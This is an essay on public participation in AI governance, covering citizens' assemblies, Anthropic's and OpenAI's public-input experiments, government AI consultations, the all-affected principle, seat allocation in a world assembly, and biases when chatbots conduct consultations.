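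Reviewing an accident afterward works best when people can recover from it. In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of modified bacteria down a sink. The company said the organism wasn't dangerous, and its president sampled water from the sewers and answered pointed questions from city officials. An assembly could question an AI company in the same way after a cyberattack. It could do nothing useful after a permanent loss of control, so protection against that would have to come entirely from limits set beforehand.

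### Evidence the public cannot see

A panel judging a frontier model might need test results that would also help criminals. The proposal for dividing the work gives this as a reason to keep assemblies out of technical diagnosis. This is a weaker reason to exclude them from decisions about acceptable risk, because for those decisions members would need to know how often an attack succeeds, what it costs and who might suffer, but not how to carry it out. AISI's public account of Zero Energy already includes the success rates.

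When a panel does need secret information, American criminal courts offer a partial model. A 1980 law allows judges to let prosecutors replace a classified document with an unclassified summary, provided the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence. A panel could also rely on summaries if someone independent of the developer had read the originals and confirmed that the summaries were fair. The Cambridge board had the right to ask for plans and reports directly, and an AI panel that saw only what a company chose to show it would be in a much weaker position.

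### Dangers that experts cannot estimate

Experts disagree so widely about loss of control of AI that no briefing paper could give a panel an agreed probability. Cambridge councillor Saundra Graham found it odd in 1976 that politicians "known to make crazy decisions" had to settle a question because scientists were so divided. Laypeople can still decide who has to prove what, even though they can't estimate the risk better than the experts.

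Suppose an assembly accepts at most a 1% chance of some disaster, and credible experts' estimates range from 0.01% to 10%. If the developer must show that the risk is below 1%, the project stops, but if the regulator must show that it is above 1%, the project goes ahead on the same evidence. Choosing between these rules means deciding how cautious to be and who should bear the consequences of a mistake, and a biologist or an AI researcher has no special claim to decide that for everyone else.

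The Cambridge board put the burden of proof on the scientists and still approved most of their work, because they could meet it with physical containment and weakened bacteria. When biologists complained that suitable organisms might not exist, the city's new health commissioner replied that this was "a motivation to create them". A strict rule could likewise push AI developers to invent better safeguards. But nobody can test whether people could keep control of a system much more capable than themselves as directly as microbiologists could test whether a strain survived outside the laboratory. For such a system, the same burden of proof might amount to a ban, and the members should know that before they vote.

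People often accept an authority whose reasoning they can't follow, as patients do with surgeons, because they can check its record. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this fails if the authority is so much more capable that people can't judge its results either. Checks that normally work independently, such as holding an institution to account and correcting it, would then fail together because they all depend on human oversight.

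Rost's argument is about a hypothetical superintelligent AI with the power to govern, so it doesn't apply to today's evaluators, who are people. It would begin to apply if evaluators came to depend on AI systems to test other AI systems and could no longer check the results themselves. A panel would then gain little by questioning them. While human evaluators can still explain their findings, an assembly could decide whether a company may train a system that no person can assess. Its members would not need to know the probability of disaster to make that decision.

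## Whether anyone has to act on what the public says

Suppose a citizens' assembly decided that no company may train an AI system that human evaluators cannot assess. Under current law, a developer could start training such a system the next day. Whether the developer had broken its word would depend on which of four things it had promised.

1. To listen. The decision maker receives people's views and considers them. Outsiders can rarely check whether it did.
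2. To reply with reasons. It publishes what it accepts and refuses, and explains why.
3. To put the result to a vote. A parliament, an electorate or a company's board has to vote on the recommendation by a set date. It can vote no, but only on the record.
4. To obey. The result is binding.

Professionals who run consultations use a similar scale, which goes from informing the public to empowering it. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) reproduces the promise for the top level: "We will implement what you decide."

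American environmental law has traditionally required agencies to reply to public comments, but it doesn't stop them from going ahead. President Macron appeared to promise French citizens a vote on their climate proposals, but many never got one in their original form. Some of the Ohio votes on data centres were binding. When AI companies have asked the public about their models, none has done more than reply.

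### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written statement of how they should behave. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to test what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure.

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI.
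2. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". That left 275 statements.
4. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other.
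5. The researchers took the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. They then reworded these as instructions and trained a model on them.

The lowest score among the accepted statements was about 0.72. A statement that 86% of each group supported would pass (0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.74), but one with 95% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller would fail (0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57), even though a large majority of participants agreed with it. This prevents the larger group from outvoting the smaller, but it also excludes any demand that divides the public, however many people support it.

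The researchers trained a second model in the same way, but with Anthropic's own constitution. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. In tests, the model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories, including disability. It scored almost the same as the other model in language (72.3% against 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). Human raters found the two models about equally helpful but judged Anthropic's slightly less harmful, a difference that was barely statistically significant. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why it was real, while the other declined to answer.

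About a thousand people with no special training measurably changed a model's behaviour without much reducing its abilities, but it was a test model. In March 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the reasons for them. It lists five people and "several Claude models" as authors, along with many other contributors. Anthropic says it asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments. Willison (2026) counted 15 outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy. Landemore objects that the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in writing the document.

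Anthropic could fairly answer that votes on one-line statements suit a list of rules but are a poor way to write a long argument. It could still have published a draft, invited comments and replied to the main ones. It had shown that it could reach people in 2025, when it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope to use it for.

### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

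OpenAI began by paying outside teams to design and test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that the company gave $100,000 to each of ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants.

*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team from the British think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, consulted 1,067 people online. Of 389 statements about general priorities for governing AI, 307 won at least 70% agreement. When a youth group considered 51 statements about how AI should vary between regions and cultures, only two reached that level. People agreed on broad aims but disagreed about the particular rules that a developer has to write. The sample was also far from representative, since half of the international group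 worked in or around AI.

vTaiwan's earlier consultations had usually led to a decision by Taiwan's parliament. This one ended with a report to OpenAI, and nothing obliged the company to use it. Devine and colleagues asked for future exercises to be connected to "outcomes that matter to the participants".

OpenAI had some reason to be cautious about promising more. VentureBeat reports that many of the ten teams found public opinion could change from one day to the next. A company would be unwise to bind itself to one day's answer. Still, the programme seems to have had little effect. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, finds that attempts to govern AI's values democratically "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted". Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

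OpenAI's next attempt is easier to trace. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Each person looked at between 5 and 20 prompts selected by OpenAI, ranked four possible answers to each one and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80% of the time. That figure probably overstates how well the Model Spec matches people's views, because the AI model had already learned from data on human preferences. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

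OpenAI's staff, with help from AI, turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and an internal review decided which to adopt. One change clarified that models may write political material for a broad audience, whatever the topic, candidate or party. Many participants also wanted models to write political messages tailored to individuals, and erotica for consenting adults. The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published that October still prohibited tailored political messages and allowed erotica only in special contexts, such as scientific or artistic ones.

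OpenAI was probably right to reject the participants' preference on tailored political messages. They judged one answer at a time, so someone who would like a political argument written for her may not have considered a campaign that sends a million of them, each playing on a different person's fears. If OpenAI had promised to obey the participants, it would have had to adopt a rule that many of them might have rejected after more thought. Replying to them with reasons carried no such risk, and OpenAI did publish an account of what it had turned down. It did not, however, ask the participants whether its final wording reflected what they meant.

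### What the companies have not asked

Meta has brought more people together for discussion than either company. Landemore describes a 2022 forum on bullying in its virtual reality products, in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries deliberated in small online groups. Two later forums, each with more than 1,000 people, covered generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Landemore thinks Meta proved that deliberation works on a large scale, but doesn't credit the forums with changing any particular product.

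None of these companies asked the public whether or when to build a model. Anthropic told its participants that they were writing rules for a chatbot. OpenAI asked which of four answers people liked best. Participants in the Chatham House project could raise any subject, but no decision about training depended on what they said. Stanford's 2025 industry forum was also based on the assumption that companies would build AI agents.

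A company has innocent reasons to consult the public only about how its models behave. It can change a sentence in a rulebook within weeks, whereas cancelling a training run could be very expensive. The public also already has opinions about chatbots and needs little briefing. But a patient whose hospital is vulnerable to an AI-assisted attack gains very little from a say in how friendly Claude should be. She would be protected by rules about when a model must refuse to help an attacker. OpenAI says that the higher a rule ranks in its hierarchy, the less likely it is to adopt the public's proposals, so people had the least influence over the rules that override all the others. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover a company's organisational or governance decisions, and warn that it could distract people from them.

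Google DeepMind has come a little closer to those decisions. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people helped divide an imaginary budget among AI safety priorities. Each person tried three methods: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI model that decided alone. Most people preferred to take part themselves, and they liked the single model least. Sending an agent closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness between the single model and taking part directly, and 68% of the gap in satisfaction.

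Agents could make it practical to consult people about a training run. A developer might let the agents read confidential test results that it would never show a thousand strangers. But people could not easily check what their agents had done with the information, and some people would be better represented than others. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent pulled the final budget closer to its client's wishes if it spoke later or if the client told it to write longer messages or cooperate less. These effects matter little while the budget is imaginary, but if a company had to obey the result, people who knew how to instruct their agents would have more power than people who didn't.

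### Three government consultations

Aaronson and Moreno examined what three governments, which answer to voters, did after asking the public for comments on AI.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Publishing the weights of powerful models | A national roadmap for ethical AI | Safe and responsible AI |
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
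| Comments | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 57.5% | Individuals, 36% of published comments |
| What followed | A report that did not show how comments had influenced it | A final roadmap six days later, much like the draft | A detailed response and a temporary expert group |

The American consultation drew about one comment for every million residents. It asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before comments opened and did not attach it to the announcement, so one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and used the relevant ones, but six days was little time to do that, even for only 73 comments.

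Australia made more of an effort. Officials held 11 roundtables and an online town hall that 345 people attended, and their response in January 2024 linked particular concerns to particular actions. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was responsive, meaning that none really changed its policy because of the comments. This is slightly unfair to Australia, since they also report that comments influenced its decision to set up the expert group. But the group was a small result for 510 submissions, because it was temporary and finished its work in September 2024.

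The American case shows how hard it is to tell whether public comments influenced a decision. Many anonymous commenters argued strongly for open models, and in July 2024 the agency advised against restricting open model weights for the time being. The commenters may have persuaded the officials, but the officials may equally have held that view already or heard it from technology companies. The agency had no legal duty to answer the comments because it was preparing a report rather than a regulation, and its reasons for accepting or rejecting them remain unclear.

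People seem to be aware that governments seldom act on what the public tells them. In an OECD survey that Aaronson and Moreno cite, an average of 32% of people across member countries thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation. People who don't expect their opinions to be adopted have little reason to submit them.

### Snohomish County

Local government may be a better place to look for results, because the officials who consult the public can often carry out its recommendations themselves. In 2026 Snohomish County, in Washington state, held a citizens' assembly on how the county itself should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends. They discussed bias, accuracy, transparency, the environmental effects of data centres, and how AI might improve county services. They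 considered more than 50 recommendations and approved 35.

Two speakers from the county, Jared Mead and Nate Nehring, were due to discuss the assembly with its organisers and a member at an online event on 2 November. Taking part is a form of listening, but it does not commit the county to any of the assembly's 35 recommendations. In a proper reply, the county would go through them one by one and say which it will adopt, by when, and why it rejects the rest. A year later, anyone could check whether the county's own offices had made the promised changes, which would be much easier than tracing the effect of a comment on a national AI strategy.

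The county can give such a reply partly because the subject is narrow. A county can decide whether its staff may use a chatbot to draft letters, but not whether OpenAI trains another model. Even if Snohomish County did everything its assembly asked, we would learn little about how a government would treat an assembly that wanted to stop a model from being trained.

### "GM Nation?"

In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate, "GM Nation?", on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. An independent board ran it. The government promised a written response but did not promise to follow the result. People held more than 600 meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires, and more than half of respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

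Because anyone could take part, opponents had good reason to do so. A separate survey of the general public found far more undecided people, though it also found few supporters. Ministers could therefore doubt that the questionnaires represented public opinion.

In March 2004 the government responded by agreeing in principle to one variety of GM maize and opposing the growing of GM beet and oilseed rape, rather than banning or approving all GM crops. Many campaigners concluded that ministers had made up their minds before the debate. The decisions closely followed the government's own field trials, which had found that growing the GM beet and rape was worse for farmland wildlife than growing the ordinary crops, while growing the GM maize was better. The government might therefore have made the same choices without the debate.

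About three weeks later Bayer, the company behind the maize, abandoned the crop, saying the government's conditions had made it uneconomic. British farmers grew no commercial GM crops in the years that followed, so the opponents got what they wanted even though the government had refused to promise it. But it is hard to say how much the debate contributed, because British supermarkets had already begun removing GM ingredients from their own products in 1999, when their customers objected. If Bayer expected nobody to buy the maize, it had little reason to accept strict conditions.

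### Influence or cover

People who defend advisory exercises have good evidence in the supermarkets, which dropped GM ingredients because they cared what customers thought, even though no law required it. Landemore expects a global AI constitution to work partly this way, since governments and campaigners could quote it against anyone who ignored it. On a smaller scale, if a company published the public's recommendations on its next model, its employees and customers could ask why it had departed from them. This pressure would be weakest where outsiders can't see what the company is doing, as with models it uses only internally.

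Critics think such exercises mainly lend legitimacy to choices a company has already made. OpenAI says that greater legitimacy for the way it shapes its models' behaviour is "a key goal" of its work. There is nothing wrong with wanting that, but people who helped to choose how a chatbot behaves have not approved the decision to build it. A company that cites its consultations as permission to take risks is claiming more than the participants agreed to.

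So far, the critics' account fits large decisions better than small ones. Public input did change a principle in Claude's constitution and some wording in the Model Spec, but neither change would have been much of a sacrifice for the developers. No developer is known to have delayed or abandoned a model because a public exercise recommended it. This is weak evidence of how developers would respond to such a recommendation, because none of them has asked the public whether to delay or abandon a model.

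A count of accepted recommendations wouldn't show how much influence the public had, because the company may have already planned to do some of what was recommended. If a company adopts 12 of an assembly's 20 proposals but had already planned 11 of them, the assembly changed one decision. If another company adopts only four, none of which it had planned, it has given the public more influence. To tell these cases apart, a company could give an outside auditor its written plans before the assembly meets, and the auditor would publish them afterwards. The most informative proposals would be those that are expensive to adopt, such as delaying a release by three months.

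Researchers could test the claim about reputation by following companies that reject public recommendations. If the claim is true, those companies should lose more staff, customers or government contracts than similar companies that accept the recommendations.

Testing the charge about legitimacy would require an experiment. Researchers could tell half of a representative sample that a company had consulted 1,000 people about its chatbot's behaviour, tell the other half nothing, and ask everyone whether the company should be free to train a much more powerful model. If the first half were more willing to allow it, the consultation would have won the company approval for something the 1,000 people never discussed.

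## Whose preferences count when the risk crosses borders

Anthropic asked only American adults to suggest principles for Claude, although people all over the world use it. OpenAI recruited participants in 19 countries, but only people who could read English. Neither company had promised to obey the result, so whom they asked mattered little. A company or government that made such a promise would first have to decide which public to ask.

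### Everyone affected, or everyone the law binds

The all-affected principle would give a say to everyone a decision affects. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw that it had strange implications. A friend from Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be allowed to vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them, and Dahl wondered whether the friend had a point.

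In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), which Knowledge Should Be Free (2021) summarises, Robert Goodin found a logical problem with the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. Nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made. Suppose there is a vote on whether a developer may release a model that can break into hospital networks. A patient in Nairobi should have a vote only if the result is in favour of release, because otherwise the decision doesn't affect her. The organisers therefore can't draw up the list of voters until they know the result, which they can't get without the list.

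Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. But whoever writes the ballot could exclude people by leaving out the options that would affect them, so he extends the principle to every question that voters might be asked. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) accepts that nearly everyone in the world should therefore have a vote on nearly everything. He isn't worried about including too many people, because those with no stake would vote at random and cancel one another out. As he says, this assumes that people vote purely on their interests. Someone in Lagos with no stake in a Californian zoning dispute may instead vote based on a strong opinion about American technology companies.

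Training a model that might escape human control would expose everyone to some risk, whether or not any harm followed. The organisers therefore wouldn't need such an elaborate argument to know in advance that everyone belonged on the list.

The main rival to Goodin's rule is the all-subjected principle, under which people should have a say in the laws a government can force them to obey. A government can fine or imprison the people under its laws, so it owes them in particular a say in making those laws. The all-subjected principle also keeps the electorate stable, so the people who vote for a tax also live with what it pays for. By contrast, Goodin's rule would give Indian and Chinese voters more than a third of the votes on American school budgets.

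Goodin answers with the example of a fishing quota, which binds only a country's own fishermen but also affects fishermen from other countries. Similarly, an American law on training runs would bind developers in the United States, but if it were too lax, people abroad would bear much of the risk. The all-subjected principle helps even less where no law exists, because a private developer doesn't command the patient in Nairobi to do anything.

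Fung and Gray discuss a similar case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021), in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Texas doesn't care, and the federal government hardly notices. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, and one country that stands to lose sends soldiers to stop him. They point out that the countries harmed would have had no say even if American voters had fully supported the project. A single company training a dangerous model would be in much the same position as the billionaire, except that anyone can measure sulphur in the air, while governments could argue for years about whether the model was dangerous.

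It makes sense for only Americans to elect Congress, but that doesn't entitle them alone to accept a chance of catastrophe on behalf of everyone else. Foreigners could have some influence without voting, for example through a right to speak or a duty on the developer to study the effects on them. Goodin himself suggests compensation under international law, since a world electorate is out of reach. Governments have occasionally agreed to this. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms in Washington state, and ordered limits on the smelter's emissions. Compensation would be no use after a permanent loss of control of AI, but Kenya might make a similar claim after a cyberattack if it could prove which model the attacker had used and if the United States agreed to arbitration, as Canada had.

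Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose giving everyone the same total amount of voting power and letting them divide it among decisions as they like. A Kenyan could save her votes for decisions about AI and ignore those about American schools. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby compare this proposal with weighting each vote by how much the decision affects the voter. The proposal deals with Dahl's worry, but it needs a world electoral system, which nobody has built.

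### A thousand seats

If organisers filled a 1,000-seat world assembly by population, each seat would represent about 8.2 million people.

| Place | Seats, approximately | Main part in frontier AI |
|---|---:|---|
| India | 178 | Very many users |
| China | 170 | Leading developers of models with downloadable weights |
| United States | 42 | Most of the leading developers |
| Kenya | 7 | Users |
| South Korea | 6 | Much of the memory used with AI chips |
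| Taiwan | 3 | Most of the advanced chips |
| Netherlands | 2 | The machines that make those chips |

The United States and China would have about 212 seats between them, so the other members could outvote them by more than three to one. South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands could probably do the most to enforce a limit on the two host countries by withholding parts and machines, but together they would have only 11 seats.

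Other formulas would help the United States a little. If seats were allocated by the square root of population, it would have about half as many as China instead of a quarter. Under the UN General Assembly's rule of one vote per country, it would have as many votes as India, but also only as many as Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people. Neither formula would give the United States the veto it has at the International Monetary Fund, where it holds about 16.5% of the votes and the most important decisions need 85%. Powerful states have usually joined international bodies on terms that let them block decisions they dislike. An AI assembly that offered those terms would give a veto to the governments whose companies create the risk.

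An American president who already wanted a shared slowdown might accept an assembly without a veto, since its limits would also apply to Chinese developers and Beijing couldn't control it either. A president who wanted to win the race wouldn't have that reason to accept it. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. China has been more open to global governance and that year proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, but governments would run it.

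If the US government ignored the assembly, Americans could still take part and quote its conclusions at home. If the Chinese government stopped organisers from recruiting in China, they would have to leave about 170 seats empty or fill them with Chinese people living abroad, whose views may be quite different. The assembly could then no longer claim to speak for humanity. Other governments might still adopt its limits and ban the sale of any model that broke them. A developer that risked losing the European or Indian market would have good reason to change what it releases, but much less reason to change what it trains or uses internally.

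### Attempts to represent the world

The 2021 Global Assembly on climate change showed that it is possible to recruit ordinary people worldwide. Its organisers picked 100 places by a lottery weighted towards densely populated places, and a local organisation in each one looked for willing candidates. A second lottery produced 100 members who roughly matched the world's population on traits such as age, sex and education. They met online, with interpreters, for 68 hours over about 11 weeks.

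The assembly ran alongside the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens’ Assembly*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed it as "a practical way" to speed up action. But no government had promised to respond, and it is hard to find a decision at the summit that the assembly changed. It also had only 100 members, so at least 93 of the UN's 193 member states had no one in it.

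In their early 2024 Democracy Without Borders article, Landemore and Rich Wilson hoped that a permanent global assembly would be launched at a UN summit that September, and they wanted it to take up AI. The agreement that governments reached there did not create one. The article also describes an earlier proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to add a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or to replace the appointed members with one. A company could do this voluntarily, without anyone having to persuade Washington, and it would give foreigners real power over training and release. OpenAI has not adopted the proposal.

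Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out five ways to organise a worldwide discussion of AI.

1. Citizens review the work of AI summits and scientific reports.
2. An independent global assembly meets on AI.
3. Organisers around the world hold a series of separate dialogues.
4. People contribute through technology that collects and combines their views.
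5. Organisers of other public deliberations add AI to their subjects.

A review linked to a summit probably has the best chance of reaching ministers, who will already be gathered on a known date, but the ministers would also set the agenda. An independent assembly could ask whether anyone should train a particular kind of model, though nobody would have to respond. Separate dialogues could reach people who would never join a video call, but someone would have to combine the results of very different conversations. Adding AI as a topic in other deliberations would be cheap but would leave little time to explain it.

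The Citizens' Track, a campaign that began in 2026, wants to connect local discussions to official meetings. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies calls for "docking points" in the official process, where leaders would hear and consider the findings of public deliberations. This would give the public a right to a hearing but no vote. The campaign's supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India and Ugandan Women in AI, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, according to Citizens' Track on AI. Its next big opportunity is the 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

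It launched alongside the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and over 60 ministers came. More than 1,000 organisations also took part, and more than 3,000 people attended in total. Before the meeting, the co-chairs invited written submissions and held consultations online and in person, according to Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

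Governments and organised groups were broadly represented, but ordinary people had no seats of their own. The patient in Nairobi had to hope that Kenya's delegation or some charity would raise her concerns. The meeting also had little to decide. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* describes it as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice, and it ended with a co-chairs' summary that stressed human rights, the protection of children and the gap between rich and poor countries. Five civil society coalitions then published joint recommendations for later meetings in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). According to the Global Network Initiative, Ambassador Lopez, one of the organisers, wanted the next dialogue to make a deliberate effort to include the voices missing from this one.

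### Asking through a chatbot

The first of Landemore's three tiers would avoid slow recruitment by having AI companies question their own users. Landemore argues that no government or broadcaster has ever had two-way contact with so many people at once. But even ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users make up about one in seven people worldwide. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, and more than two billion people don't use the internet.

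Organisers could correct for having too many Americans by giving more weight to each answer from an under-represented country, but they couldn't do the same for non-users, who gave no answers to weight. Suppose 30% of a country's people use chatbots. If 60% of users and 30% of non-users want faster AI development, support in the whole country is 39% (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 30%), but a consultation of users would show 60%, however many millions took part. A separate survey of non-users, by telephone or in person, would reveal the difference.

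The chatbot might also influence the answers. Dolan (2026) reports in *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* that models such as GPT-4 are far more optimistic than people about the creation of human-level AI. This bias is a concern when the chatbot is interviewing people about whether to build such AI. In an experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, American Democrats and Republicans who talked with a model biased towards the other party's views became more likely to take that party's positions.

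Landemore also warns, citing The Economist, that models hold unusually extreme values and tend to "compress the world's moral diversity". The Economist's comparison, which Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes at length, used questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running study of morals and beliefs. It placed the answers on two scales, from traditional to secular and from economic security to personal freedom. Most models' answers were more secular and more individualist than those of even the nearest rich democracies, although Grok's were much more favorable to religion. This supports the claim that models' values are extreme. The similarity of most models' answers may be what Landemore means by compression, but a model's own answers don't show how accurately it would represent other people's views.

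Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, ran a similar test on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. On 31 of 47 questions, its answers fell outside the range of national averages across 90 countries. This is less alarming than it sounds, because an answer outside that range can still be common among individuals. Claude rated the acceptability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, and the highest national average was about 9, but many people in that country must also have answered 10. Pourdavood had also chosen questions on which countries disagree most. Another result is more worrying for a global consultation. Telling Claude which country a user was writing from barely changed the substance of its advice, so as an interviewer it might lean the same way in Egypt as in Sweden.

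There is direct evidence that language models understate moral differences between countries, but it comes from much older models. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' estimates of moral attitudes in different countries with survey answers. On sex before marriage, the variance between countries (a measure of how widely they differ) was 0.219 in the survey and 0.008 in GPT-2 Large's estimates, which were nearly the same for every country. GPT-2 came out in 2019, so someone should repeat the test on current models before anyone relies on them.

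Newer models still lose minority views when they summarise. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 models summarise them. The models consistently under-represented minority positions, and the order of the opinions affected the result. The scores are rough, because the small model that produced them was trained on people's ratings but agreed with people only moderately (a correlation of about 0.48). *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) warns that summaries may also favour people who write like officials, because models learn to summarise largely from news articles and government reports. For example, a summary could include a lobbyist's memo but omit a short, angry comment from a displaced translator.

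An AI consultation would need checks at each of these points. Organisers could give the same answers, in different orders, to models from rival companies and publish where the summaries differed. They could then show the summary to a random sample of contributors and ask whether it included their view. They should also release the original answers, without names, so that outsiders could look for what the models had missed.

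### Results by region

Landemore would report results by region instead of as one global average. People in Western countries, for example, may put more weight on privacy and caution, while people in Africa and India may care more about development and control of their own data. If 70% of one region wanted a pause in AI development and 30% of another region of equal size did, the average of 50% would describe neither region.

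Reporting opinion by region requires more people than a proportional assembly provides. With 42 American members, the margin of error for American opinion would be about 15 percentage points. Organisers could reduce this to about three points by questioning 1,000 people in every region, then weight the results by population only when calculating a world total. They should also publish the divisions within each region, since an average for Africa would hide as much as an average for the world.

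A company can follow different regional preferences about privacy or how a chatbot talks, but it can't train a model for one region and leave it untrained for another. For the gravest risks, someone therefore has to combine the regional answers into one decision. A simple world majority would let Asia, with nearly 60% of the population, decide alone. Requiring a majority in every region would protect smaller ones, but the outcome would then depend on whether those majorities were needed to approve a training run or to ban it. If five of six regions favoured a run, the first rule would block it and the second would allow it. For a risk that people cannot escape, requiring every region's approval seems fairer, although it would let one region deny everyone else the benefits.

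### Answers from people who cannot speak freely

Many governments punish people who criticise official policy. A Chinese respondent asked whether her country should slow its AI development may give the answer she thinks is safe. Asking her through a chatbot makes this worse, because the chatbot can link her words to an account.

The language of the consultation could also affect the result. The Economist describes research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less free a country's media were, the more favourable the answers in its language were to its government. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, found that answers to 260 survey questions depended more on whether they asked in English or Chinese than on which of four models they used. An AI interviewer might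 therefore be biased towards the official view in the places where people are least able to contradict it.

Pollsters can partly remedy this with a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "the government should stop companies from training more powerful AI". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement, and in most cases nobody can tell which of them do. When Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in China, estimated support for the Communist Party was between 50% and 70%, compared with over 90% under direct questioning.

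A list experiment needs a large sample and measures what people think but not why. It can't replace a citizens' assembly, whose members have to argue with one another. An assembly could hold secret ballots, keep Chinese members' names and faces out of its publications and let them submit questions in writing, but their government might still find out who took part. If the Chinese members' secret votes differed sharply from the results of a list experiment in China, the organisers should publish both and treat the votes as less reliable.
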